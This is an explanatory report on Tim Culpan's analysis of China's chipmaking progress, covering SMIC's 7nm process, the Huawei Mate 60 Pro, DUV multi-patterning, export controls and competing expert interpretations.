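# Tim Culpan on China's chipmaking progress, SMIC and self-sufficiency

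## Background: Tim Culpan, SMIC and chipmaking without the newest machines

Tim Culpan is a Taiwan-based technology journalist who writes about Asian electronics companies and their supply chains. According to Ghost Island Media, a podcast producer that interviewed him in 2026, he was a Bloomberg technology reporter from 2006 to 2016 and a Bloomberg Opinion columnist from 2016 to 2024. He now writes the newsletter Culpium, which began as a sideline. In *Welcome to Tim Culpan's Substack*, he told subscribers to expect perhaps one email a month because his Bloomberg job limited outside work. When he restarted the newsletter after a break, he promised in *Culpium is Back* to publish exclusive news and analysis backed by data, and no rewritten press releases. He also compiles a monthly index of the revenues of 35 companies that supply AI hardware.

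Culpan's columns often covered China's chip industry. He wrote one in September 2023, days after Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone, and TechCentral, a South African news site, republished it. He argued that the phone's Chinese-made processor was a modest advance by known methods, that US export controls had gaps, and that China would probably stall near the 5nm generation. Much of that argument depends on how a factory can print features finer than its machines can resolve, and how much doing so costs.

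### The companies and the 7nm generation

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, sells phones and telecoms network equipment. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the phones' Kirin processors but has no factory, so it depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For years it mainly used TSMC of Taiwan. That arrangement ended in 2020. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that TSMC said it would stop shipping to HiSilicon on 15 September to comply with new US rules. The obvious replacement was SMIC of Shanghai, China's biggest foundry, but its technology was years behind TSMC's.

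Both foundries buy lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193nm, and China already owns many of them. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, and China cannot buy them.

A foundry names each generation of its manufacturing technology, or process node, with a number, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number once corresponded roughly to a physical dimension, but it no longer measures any one feature. In TSMC's first 7nm process, for example, the most tightly packed wires sit about 40nm apart, centre to centre. Comparisons between companies are therefore loose, and "7nm-class" means only that a process packs transistors about as densely as other companies' 7nm. SMIC labels the processes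 that followed its 14nm generation N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of using nanometre numbers, and it made the Mate 60 Pro's processor with N+2.

TSMC started shipping 7nm chips in 2018, five years before Huawei's phone, at first using only DUV machines. SMIC followed the same route. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that it had spent years stockpiling equipment, including the ASML models that made the industry's first 7nm chips. The step mattered more politically than technically, because Washington had set its limit for SMIC at 10nm since 2020, and a 7nm-class chip went past it.

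### How a lithography machine prints a circuit

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that a lithography machine is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Developing the coating turns the image into a stencil, and an etching tool cuts the pattern through the stencil into the material underneath. The factory strips off the coating, adds new material and starts on the next layer.

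Light spreads as it passes through small openings, and this blurs fine detail. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

R = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The coefficient k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the mask design and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers work hard to lower k1, but according to ASML it cannot go below 0.25.

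For the best DUV machines, ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives a numerical aperture of 1.35. They reach it by projecting the light through a film of water between lens and wafer, a method called immersion; without the water, an aperture above 1 is impossible. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines have to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. With the k1 values that such machines achieve in practice, the formula gives:

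- DUV: 0.266 × 193nm / 1.35 ≈ 38nm
- EUV: 0.318 × 13.5nm / 0.33 ≈ 13nm

EUV thus prints features about a third the size of DUV's, despite its weaker optics. SMIC cannot close this gap by tuning its process. DUV's k1 of 0.266 is already close to the physical limit of 0.25, and reaching that limit would only shrink its features to about 36nm.

### Double and quadruple patterning

In a dense pattern of parallel lines, R is the width of one line or one gap. The pitch, which is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, is twice R. A single DUV exposure can therefore print a pitch as small as about 76nm. TSMC's first 7nm process needed a pitch of about 40nm for its wires and about 30nm for its fins, the thin walls of silicon that form the transistors.

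Multi-patterning gets around this by building one dense layer through several printing or etching steps. The most direct version puts every other line on one mask and the rest on a second, so each mask has a pitch of 80nm, which the machine can print. The factory prints the first set of lines and etches it into a hard protective film. It then coats the wafer again, prints the second set in the gaps and etches once more, leaving lines in the film at a 40nm pitch. Using four masks can tighten the pitch further, but it adds two more rounds of printing and etching.

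The weakness of this method is alignment. If lines and gaps are each 20nm wide and the second exposure lands 4nm too far to the right, the gaps to the right of the new lines shrink to 16nm and those to the left grow to 24nm. Wires that are too close can interfere with one another or short-circuit. The problem gets worse with four masks, because neighbouring lines may come from different exposures, each with its own error.

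A second version, self-aligned double patterning, uses a single exposure to place all the lines:

1. The factory prints temporary bars at a pitch of 80nm and trims each to a width of 20nm.
2. It deposits a film 20nm thick, which covers the tops and sides of the bars evenly.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the bars.
4. It dissolves the bars. Each leaves behind two thin walls, and the walls form a stencil with a pitch of 40nm.

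Quadruple patterning repeats the last three steps, using the walls as the bars. Bars printed at 120nm yield lines at 60nm and then 30nm, which is fine enough for the fins. In theory, a DUV machine limited to 76nm can reach 38nm by doubling and 19nm by quadrupling.

Here the thickness of the film sets the spacing, so there is no second set of lines to misplace, but bars of the wrong width still cause errors. If the bars come out 22nm wide instead of 20nm, the finished gaps alternate between 22nm and 18nm, and the unevenness carries through a second round of doubling. The walls also form unbroken loops around each bar, while a circuit needs separate segments. Cutting the loops takes more masks, each of which has to line up with the lines already on the wafer.

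### What the extra steps cost

A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour finishes only 50 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures, and each pass also needs its own coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. Culpan's column, as carried by TechCentral, cites Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who estimates that SMIC can reach 7nm by running the lithography step four times or more, as TSMC did before it. Culpan added that this means four sets of tools instead of one, with higher costs and slower output, but he considered the extra expense marginal. The figure of four sets fits a layer split among four masks better than it fits self-aligned patterning, which shifts much of the added work to deposition and etching tools. With either method, only the densest layers need multiple patterning.

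Added steps can lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which Culpan did not discuss. Each step can ruin a chip through a stray particle, an incomplete etch or a misplaced line. The simplest model of yield is Y = e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a chip of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone processor, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 90%. If the extra steps raise the defect rate to 0.3, the yield falls to 74% and the wafer cost per good chip rises by about a fifth.

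The same rise in defects affects larger chips far more. For an AI processor of six square centimetres, it cuts the yield from 55% to 17% and more than triples the wafer cost of each working chip. These defect rates are illustrative, not SMIC's, but they suggest that "marginal" may fairly describe the cost of a phone chip but not that of a big AI chip made on the same line.

### The controls in force by September 2023

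The first two US measures used the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send goods covered by US export rules to any organisation on the list. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse licences by default.

- **16 May 2019.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, HiSilicon among them, on the list. The bureau, which is the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, required a licence for every item under its rules, with a presumption of denial.
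- **18 December 2020.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added SMIC and ten related companies. The presumption of denial covered items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology. Officials would judge everything else case by case.
- **7 October 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) moved from named companies to China as a whole. Controls on chipmaking equipment began that day. Limits on help from US citizens and companies followed on 12 October, and most of the controls on advanced computing chips on 21 October. Culpan gave the threshold for chipmaking tools as those able to produce processors at 16nm or below.
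- **1 September 2023.** The Netherlands began to require export licences under the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order that the official gazette had printed on 30 June. The announcement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), called the step "country-neutral". ASML's own account, in Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, was more specific: it would need a licence for every immersion DUV machine from the model NXT:2000i onwards. EUV sales already faced restrictions, and the Dutch government controlled no other ASML system.

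The phrase "uniquely required" in the SMIC listing was open to interpretation. It clearly covered EUV machines, but immersion DUV machines were harder to fit under it because they also print older, coarser generations of chip. The Dutch order covered DUV directly but left out the older immersion models, which have the same 1.35 aperture as the newer ones and therefore the same resolution. The newer models' main advantage is more accurate alignment between exposures, which matters a great deal in multi-patterning but is not required for it.

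The Mate 60 Pro cannot show whether the Dutch controls worked. Huawei put the phone on sale in the last days of August 2023, before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, and SMIC must have made the processors earlier still. The phone was evidence about the US measures of 2019 to 2022 and the machines SMIC already had.

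## Culpan's argument: wasted state money, porous controls and a limit near 5nm

Culpan made the first half of his case in August 2022, a year before Huawei's phone appeared. He wrote in *China Has Painted Itself Into a Semiconductor Corner*, for Bloomberg, that a 20-year Chinese effort to build a chip industry had "largely failed to deliver". The US Congress had just passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in America, and he warned that Washington could waste its money in the same way.

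The corner metaphor appears only in the headline. In the text, which Business Standard republished, Culpan judged China by what he took to be Beijing's own goals of catching up with the leading foundries and ending its dependence on foreign technology. He put the cost at more than $100 billion, without giving a source or a breakdown, and noted that China was still four years behind.

### The Big Fund

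The state's main channel for this money is the Big Fund, which Beijing set up in September 2014. It buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, and it plans to sell the shares some years later. Stewart Randall, a consultant who described the fund in TechNode (2022), wrote that the finance ministry holds more than a quarter of it. The other main shareholders are state institutions and large state-owned companies. By August 2022 the fund had raised money twice. Randall's figures, in billions of yuan, give a rough picture of where it went:

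| | Phase I, from 2014 | Phase II, from 2019 to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 98.7 | about 204 |
| Invested in foundries | about 30 | 55 |
| Invested in memory | about 19 | no separate figure |
| Invested in chip design | about 20 | 18 |
| Invested in assembly, testing and packaging | about 10 | 13 |
| Invested in chipmaking equipment | 2 | about 0.5 |

The two phases come to about $45 billion at the exchange rate of the time, and the fund had yet to invest more than half of the second, so Culpan's $100 billion must include other money, such as local government spending.

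Equipment makers received very little. ASML spent the equivalent of 17.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021 alone, about seven times what both phases had put into Chinese equipment. China paid for factories and filled them with foreign machines, which left it exposed to export controls. Culpan did not mention this, though it supports his case better than some of his examples.

Culpan granted that the Big Fund had done well as an investor. It backed at least 23 companies between 2014 and 2019 and began selling after their share prices soared. But he saw little evidence that it had sped up the industry, and SMIC was his main example. In December 2014 SMIC built its first 28nm phone processor for the American company Qualcomm, a little more than three years after TSMC had done something similar. In 2015 the fund agreed to buy almost $400 million of new SMIC shares. Seven years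 later SMIC was four years behind at 7nm. Culpan wrote that the gap had "barely narrowed", though by his own figures it had slightly widened.

But a steady gap is weak evidence that the money achieved nothing. TSMC had gone from 28nm to 7nm in the meantime, and SMIC had to advance almost as fast just to stay three or four years behind. Culpan himself named Intel and GlobalFoundries as well-funded companies that had failed to keep up. To show that the fund made no difference, he would have needed to estimate where SMIC would have been without it.

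Other writers that month judged the fund less harshly. A Taipei Times commentary credited it with "substantial results" and a string of national champions. The New York Times (2022) called the results mixed, but people in the industry told the paper that Chinese chipmakers had made more progress in five years than in the previous decade. Randall also judged most of the fund's big investments successful, but he agreed with Culpan that China had missed its national goal. According to him, Beijing had wanted 58% of the chips China used in 2020 to be Chinese-made, and in 2021 the share was 16%. Culpan's verdict of failure is sound for self-sufficiency, since China remained dependent on imports, but it is much less secure for the companies, because the fund had helped to build some competitive ones.

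Randall's clearest examples of waste came from local governments. A district of Nanjing put more than 2 billion yuan into Dehuai Semiconductor in 2017, when the district's annual budget was 2.56 billion. In Wuhan, HSMC promised chips as advanced as 7nm and won city money although none of its founders had worked in the industry.

### Unigroup and the corruption inquiries

Culpan's other main example was Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, which tried to enter the industry through acquisitions. Under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, it paid $2.6 billion for two Chinese chip companies, Spreadtrum and RDA. American Affairs reports that Unigroup, "awash in cheap capital", failed in a $23 billion bid for a foreign memory maker and then bought the networking company H3C for $2.3 billion. In 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, it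 announced a takeover of the French company Linxens, also for $2.6 billion. Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020, and its rescue cost about $9 billion.

From mid-July 2022, China's anti-corruption agency announced a series of inquiries. The targets included Zhao; Ding Wenwu, the president of the Big Fund; Lu Jun, who ran the firm that managed the fund's investments; and Xiao Yaqing, the minister of industry. Randall's list in TechNode gives names and posts but no charges. The New York Times reported corruption allegations against several of the executives and said it was unclear whether the minister's case was connected to theirs.

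Culpan took his account of the motive from Bloomberg News, which had reported that the inquiries stemmed from leaders' anger over the failure to replace American components. An agency report, TechCentral's *Chinese anger over inability to compete with US in chips* (2022), describes the same frustration. Culpan first wrote that the architects of the policy "may be facing the music" for poor technology, but in the next paragraph he said in his own voice, without the "may", that they "are being brought to account". A corruption inquiry is poor evidence about technology, though, since officials can take bribes while the companies they fund do well.

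Culpan credited Unigroup with one success, the memory maker YMTC, but dismissed it as largely a public-relations win. Memory, he wrote, is a commodity, "the silicon equivalent of a filing cabinet", and does not do the computing that AI or missile guidance needs. This understates the importance of memory in general, since AI servers depend on fast memory placed right next to the processor, as Culpan explained in a 2024 interview. His point is stronger for YMTC's main product, flash memory, which stores data for the long term.

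Culpan blamed the failure on China's attempt to go it alone, while TSMC and Samsung relied on suppliers in the US, Japan and Europe. He called this a problem "of China's own making" and predicted that a China determined to be both strong and isolated would end up only isolated. China had chosen self-sufficiency as a goal, but Washington caused some of its isolation. Culpan himself wrote that the US government had vetoed Unigroup's plan to invest almost $4 billion in the American storage company Western Digital. By 2022 Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC.

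### The bitcoin chip and the soufflé

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined an SMIC-made processor from a bitcoin-mining machine called the MinerVa and found features small enough to count as 7nm. Culpan complained that people looking at China's achievements were "mostly finding what they seek, and ignoring the rest".

Culpan saw little evidence that SMIC could produce chips with high yield or at large scale. TSMC and Samsung had done both when they began mass production at 7nm four years earlier. He compared SMIC to a novice cook who keeps trying and eventually makes a couple of good soufflés, while a master succeeds almost every time and can make them in quantity.

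The kind of chip mattered too. A mining chip repeats one small calculating circuit many times. A phone processor combines what ChinaTalk called "every kind of IP possible", meaning ready-made circuit designs for separate jobs such as cellular communication, graphics, image processing and AI. A foundry can therefore make a working mining chip well before its process is ready for phone processors.

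Culpan also wondered how SMIC had reached 7nm after being cut off, as he put it, from Western equipment. He noted TechInsights' view that older machines could make such chips, though with more difficulty. He also mentioned TSMC's past lawsuits accusing SMIC of stealing technology, but added that nobody had accused SMIC of wrongdoing over 7nm.

### The Mate 60 Pro column

Neither Huawei nor SMIC had published details of the processor in Huawei's new phone, so Culpan relied on other evidence in a column that TechCentral ran on 4 September 2023. Tests showed the phone downloading at more than 350 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G iPhone. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told him the chip's size and performance meant SMIC had almost certainly made it at "7nm or better". A teardown by TechInsights that week identified the chip as the Kirin 9000s. Culpan also noted that HiSilicon listed it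 as 5nm, while other reports put it at 7nm.

Because the MinerVa chip had already shown SMIC working at 7nm, Culpan called the new chip "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Patel was more positive, saying, "It's a breakthrough, but not unexpected." Patel also gave the technical explanation, which was repeated exposures on older machines. Eight days later, he and two colleagues published a much harsher assessment of the export controls than Culpan's.

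The judgement about cost was Culpan's own. He called the extra expense of repeated exposures "marginal" and said that good management could reduce it. A few paragraphs later, he compared the method to a plane with more engines than it needs and conceded that it might be "overkill, inefficient and expensive".

The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different totals. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor costs $60 to make with EUV and $100 with repeated DUV exposures. The foundry's cost rises by two thirds, but the extra $40 is less than 5% of the price of a $900 Huawei phone. A Taipei Times commentary of 14 September 2023 went further, arguing that Huawei could disregard commercial cost altogether because the phone was political propaganda.

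Multi-patterning raises SMIC's costs, but under export controls much of its disadvantage is lost output. A foundry can usually make up for slow production by buying more machines, but SMIC's access to new ones depended on foreign licences. With a fixed number of machines, slower production means fewer chips, however much Huawei is willing to pay. Calling the cost "marginal" leaves out this lost output, which is one of the main ways the controls could have the delayed effect that Culpan went on to predict.

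### The jet-engine comparison

Culpan thought the phone's main lesson was about the US rules. In his account, Washington had tried to stop China from making advanced chips by restricting equipment based on the chips it could produce, but the chips a machine can produce depend on how a factory uses it. He compared the rules to a ban on jet engines that can reach 100 knots, which an aircraft maker could get around by using four weaker engines to fly just as fast.

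The comparison is a valid criticism of a rule that rates each machine by what it can do in a single pass, but that was only part of the October 2022 rules. They also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however basic, if the supplier knew that it would help make logic chips at 16nm or below in a Chinese factory. In Culpan's terms, that is a ban on selling engines of any size to a company that builds fast aircraft, so the company can't get around it by using four small engines. A buyer would have to hide where the machine was going or find a supplier outside US jurisdiction. The gaps in that part of the rules were in enforcement and in the cooperation of other countries.

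Culpan noted that although Dutch restrictions had taken effect on 1 September, ASML still had a licence to send China "three more advanced tools" by the end of the year. It did not expect permission to send more after that. The phrase "three more advanced tools" could mean three machines, which would add little to China's stock, or three models, which could amount to dozens of machines, so the size of this gap in the controls is hard to judge from the column.

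### The forecasts

Culpan urged policymakers to be patient and wrote that the true impact of the sanctions was "yet to come". He made four predictions, with different degrees of confidence:

- Chinese companies might still reach 5nm under the existing restrictions.
- Even then, they would trail TSMC, Samsung and Intel by many years.
- They were highly unlikely to get beyond 5nm with old tools, and would be stuck while their rivals advanced.
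- If they did make further breakthroughs, the US and its allies could widen the equipment ban and add materials to it.

The 5nm limit is the boldest of these claims, and Culpan gave no calculation for it. Optics alone do not impose this limit, since quadruple patterning can in theory reach a pitch of 19nm, and the tightest wires in TSMC's 5nm process are about 28nm apart. The obstacles are accumulating alignment errors, lost yield and extra steps. These worsen gradually, so a foundry that cared little about cost could go further than a commercial one.

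Culpan's wording is also open to interpretation. He set no date, and because he was writing about old tools, a Chinese-built EUV machine would not prove him wrong. He did not say whether a few working chips would count as reaching 5nm, though by his soufflé test of 2022 they would not.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Culpan used the MinerVa chip in opposite ways, but both made SMIC's latest achievement look smaller. In 2022 he treated the chip as a lucky sample that proved little, but in 2023 he cited it as proof that SMIC had already achieved 7nm, which made the phone less surprising.

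The positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a foundry can reach a node without mastering it. But by Culpan's own test, the phone should have been bigger news. Huawei was selling a complex processor to the public, which was much better evidence of scale than a mining chip. He did not return to yield or volume in the later column, and both were still unclear at the end of the year. In November, the Taipei Times (2023) wrote that the long-term question for SMIC was whether it could make sophisticated chips in volume.

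In 2022 Culpan blamed China's failure on its own choices and barely discussed US restrictions. In 2023 he blamed American rules for letting SMIC keep going. He had earlier described SMIC as cut off from Western equipment, but now stressed that machines were still arriving. In the 2023 column he first called the celebrations in Beijing premature, but by the end he called them "well deserved".

### Later remarks, 2024 and 2025

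In November 2024 Culpan returned to the subject on a podcast, Software Engineering Daily's *TSMC and the Geopolitics of the Chip Industry with Tim Culpan* (2024). According to the transcript on Metacast, he said that SMIC had caught up to where TSMC was six or seven years earlier, and called this "a pretty good feat". He still thought that China's money had "in a way, gone to waste", because the goal was to catch up and it had not. His estimates of the gap grew over time:

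| Date of the remark | What he compared | SMIC's lag behind TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 28nm phone chip of 2014 | a little over 3 years |
| August 2022 | 7nm mining chip | 4 years |
| September 2023 | 7nm phone chip | 5 years |
| November 2024 | SMIC's general level | 6 or 7 years |

The lags in the last three rows all date back to about 2018, when TSMC began shipping 7nm chips. The lag grows because Culpan keeps SMIC at 7nm as the years pass. The figures therefore repeat a single judgement, and they hold only if SMIC has stayed at that node.

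He was now more positive about the export controls and called them "surprisingly effective". He compared them to a huge parachute that slows a truck without stopping it, and expected the effect to take a few more years to show. Chinese companies had rushed to buy Dutch machines before they lost access, he said, and would buy much less foreign equipment in 2025 and 2026. He also expected China, held back at the leading edge, to flood the market with cheap chips made by older processes.

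In the same interview he gave several reasons for China's lag that had nothing to do with Washington. China lacked the right engineers, many of the best wanted to work in the US, and government policy did not reward risk. Each node also builds on the one before. By his rough count, making a chip takes 30 or 40 steps with 50 to 100 settings each, or between 1,500 and 4,000 settings to get right, and the machines arrive without a recipe. If all this is true, China would have lagged even without controls, so the lag alone doesn't show that they worked. The argument about know-how also gives SMIC some hope, since it learns something it needs for 5nm from every 7nm wafer it makes.

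Culpan defended the controls again on 3 February 2025, this time those on finished AI chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released models that many people described as comparable to OpenAI's at a fraction of the price. Some commentators concluded that chip restrictions had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient. Culpan called that argument "asinine" in Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* and credited the hedge fund's culture instead. He pointed out that one of DeepSeek's main memory-saving techniques began with a young researcher's idea. He also argued that if scarcity were the cause, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have done the same sooner.

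That last step is weak, because companies with different staff and habits can respond differently to the same shortage. Culpan's best evidence was a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was holding the company back. The remark shows that the restrictions hurt, which was Culpan's main point, but a shortage can also push engineers to economise.

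## Opposing readings of the Mate 60 Pro chip

Culpan's column was one of many attempts in September 2023 to work out what Huawei's phone meant. The economist Noah Smith noted in Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?* that it had produced "odd bedfellows", since people who wanted tougher export controls and people who wanted none both called the phone a heavy blow to the existing rules. US officials played down the phone's importance. Others argued that the controls were building up the industry they were meant to hold back. Hardly anyone disputed that SMIC had made a 7nm-class chip on DUV machines.

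### The case that the controls had failed

The harshest verdict came from Culpan's own expert. On 12 September, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear" the export controls were failing. They went further in the subtitle, writing that US sanctions "have failed".

Their case began with the Dutch rules, which left out the NXT:1980i, the older DUV model that TSMC had used to raise its 7nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month. SMIC could therefore still buy machines of that series. Most tools for depositing, etching and measuring materials work at both 28nm and 7nm. Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of ordering such tools for 28nm production and using them for 7nm, while US officials went on granting licences. In November the Taipei Times also reported that some licences had continued and, citing Reuters, that the US Justice Department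 was examining whether the American toolmaker Applied Materials had supplied SMIC through South Korea without proper licences.

Some commentators had put SMIC's yield at only 10%. Patel and colleagues called that figure nonsense and offered three pieces of evidence that the yield was good:

- Sources in China put the defect rate at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's. In the simple yield model, that means 87% of phone-sized chips work. A yield of 10% would require a defect rate of 2.3.
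- TechInsights' images of the chip showed fairly clean, even transistors and wiring, while a process with low yield tends to produce less uniform ones.
- Test results posted online varied little from one phone to another. When many chips come out slow or power-hungry, a manufacturer often relaxes its standards so that it can sell more of them, and the phones then differ noticeably.

In Zhang and Schneider's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (2023), a ChinaTalk interview, Patel admitted that this evidence was "soft". The images and test results come only from chips Huawei chose to sell, so if it had thrown away most of SMIC's output, the remaining chips could still have looked clean and performed alike. A commercial company would avoid such waste, but one that put national prestige first might accept it. The evidence makes a 10% yield doubtful but doesn't establish that the yield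 was near 87%.

The report also compared SMIC's process with Samsung's. Huawei's chip and a 2022 Qualcomm chip both contain the A510, a small processor core designed by the British company Arm. The core performed about equally well in both, although Samsung had made Qualcomm's chip on a 4nm-class process. The comparison makes SMIC's process look somewhat better than it was, because Samsung's was notoriously poor, as Patel and colleagues acknowledged.

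Their estimate of volume was a forecast. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 exposures:

15 × 165 × 720 hours / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

This assumes that the machines never stop, but only about 40 of the 60 exposures need the best machines, so 30,000 is a reasonable figure. Patel and colleagues calculated that, even if half the chips failed, so many wafers could produce more than 10 million working chips a year the size of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor. But an H100 covers about eight square centimetres, and at their own defect rate the simple model gives a yield of about a third. The factory would then produce six or seven million working chips a year if it made nothing else. Designers can also recover some faulty chips by switching off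 the damaged parts.

### How Patel and Culpan reached different conclusions

Patel had told Culpan that the chip was "not unexpected", and he kept that view. He had written about gaps in the lithography restrictions in January 2023. Culpan saw the chip's predictability as a reason for calm, but Patel and his colleagues thought it showed that Washington had ignored an obvious loophole.

| | Culpan, 4 September | Patel and colleagues, 12 September |
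|---|---|---|
| Supply of machines | ASML's shipments of its more advanced DUV tools would soon end | Machines good enough for 7nm remained on sale |
| 5nm with DUV | Possible, but probably the limit | Likely in 2025 or 2026 |
| Test of the controls | How far China trails the leading foundries | Whether China can make chips for AI and weapons |
| Advice | Be patient, and tighten the rules if China advances further | Half measures will not work |

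Patel and colleagues had the better argument about the machines, because ending sales of the newer DUV models would still let SMIC buy the model TSMC used for 7nm.

The two sides were closer on the technical limit than their tone suggests. Patel and colleagues did not predict that DUV would take China past 5nm. They argued that China could remain competitive even if it were "held back to 5nm or 7nm", by packaging several chips together and linking them with fast optical connections. They expected that within two years Chinese companies would be making large numbers of chips comparable to Nvidia's A100 on SMIC's 7nm process. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. If 7nm chips are good enough for AI, China can trail TSMC by many years and still have what Washington wanted to deny it. Culpan measured progress by the distance to TSMC, and his column does not address this argument.

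His call for patience holds up better. One of Smith's readers pointed out that a new chip takes well over a year to go from design to finished product, so Huawei had probably begun this one before the October 2022 rules. The phone was therefore a poor test of whether those rules could slow the next chip.

Patel and colleagues shared Culpan's view that Washington had room to tighten the rules. They listed 20 possible restrictions, including limits on immersion DUV machines, servicing, light-sensitive coatings and masks, but said they were not advocating any particular one. They thought the existing rules had failed, but said decisive action could still stop China's rise.

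Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who championed lithography there, thought the US was underestimating SMIC. He told Bloomberg, in the article the Taipei Times carried, that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with the ASML machines it already had. If he was right, a ban on new machines would come too late to prevent 5nm, and Washington would have to restrict servicing, spare parts and materials. Lin's judgement is credible because TSMC itself had made 7nm chips with DUV. But he was talking about what SMIC could make, not how cheaply or in what numbers, and Culpan also forecast that 5nm was possible.

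### The case that the chip was mostly a symbol

Huawei released the phone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with the commentator Bill Bishop that the timing was an "orchestrated snub". If the phone was a political gesture, Huawei needed only enough working chips to make the point.

Raimondo responded on 19 September that there was "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (2023). The Taipei Times later attributed to her the stronger claim that China lacked the capacity to do so. The difference matters because, three weeks after the launch, there was little public evidence of SMIC's volume either way. Her statement doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues, who expected large volumes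 only after SMIC had filled its new factory with machines. Neither account of her remarks gives a number for "at scale".

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued on technical grounds that production volume would be low. It said the yield from repeated DUV exposures could be as low as 15%, and that heavier use of the machines would raise energy and maintenance costs. CSIS concluded that production would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long run, and that the lack of EUV put "a hard stop" on going below 7nm.

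In a Taipei Times commentary that dismissed the phone as propaganda, Chuang Mao-chieh argued that its low price made no commercial sense. The Mate 60 series cost about NT$24,000 to NT$35,000, while Apple's and Samsung's best phones cost NT$30,000 to NT$50,000. But a lower price does not show that Huawei was losing money, since the processor accounts for only a small part of a phone's cost.

Chuang's argument also undermines that of CSIS. A low yield makes chips expensive, but that would not stop production if, as Chuang argued, Huawei could ignore commercial cost. Smith made the same objection, asking when cost had ever deterred China from making what it wanted.

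Even a very poor yield would not have kept the phone rare. Chuang cited estimates that Huawei planned to ship up to six million units in the second half of 2023. A standard wafer has room for roughly 600 chips of one square centimetre:

| Yield | Wafers needed for six million phones | Wafers a month, over six months | DUV machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | about 11,500 | about 1,900 | 1 |
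| 15% | about 67,000 | about 11,000 | 6 |

The last column uses Patel and colleagues' assumptions about speed and exposures. They had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced DUV machines, so it could have made enough chips for the phone at either yield. Brisk sales would show that the chip was more than a token effort, but not how many chips SMIC was throwing away.

Culpan's jet-engine comparison is a partial reply because it assumes that a company under sanctions will accept an inefficient method. But he had no reply to Raimondo on volume, and his 2022 soufflé test supports her caution.

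### The case that controls create captive customers

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, responded to the Mate 60 Pro by repeating an old argument that export controls encourage Chinese innovation. ASML had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the controls could plausibly have this effect. While Huawei could use TSMC, it had little reason to give SMIC its best designs. Once US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC could win Huawei's orders without having to beat TSMC. SMIC gained a demanding customer that would pay for an immature process and help improve it.

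Patel and colleagues compared this with Apple's role at TSMC, where its orders help each new process reach high yield. Huawei was well qualified, having released the first chip made on TSMC's 5nm process. Potential demand was also very large, since the ban had removed about 190 million Huawei phone processors a year from the market.

In *Huawei's chip triumph is proof that US tech war on China is sheer folly* (South China Morning Post, 2023), John Z. Lee, director of the consultancy East-West Futures, agreed with Culpan that the chip was no technological revelation. But he argued that few technologies are specific to the most advanced processes, so China's many suppliers and engineers would keep finding solutions unless foreign governments took much more drastic measures. Those measures, he wrote, would need the help of allies who feared losing business in China.

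Smith thought the idea that controls speed up innovation made little sense. He argued that Beijing was already determined to build its own chip industry, so lifting the controls would not send Chinese companies back to Qualcomm. That is true of the government but not obviously of Huawei, which had relied on TSMC until it had to stop. Smith also asked why China kept demanding an end to the controls if they helped it so much. This argument is weaker, because a policy can hurt Chinese companies now and still strengthen their domestic suppliers later.

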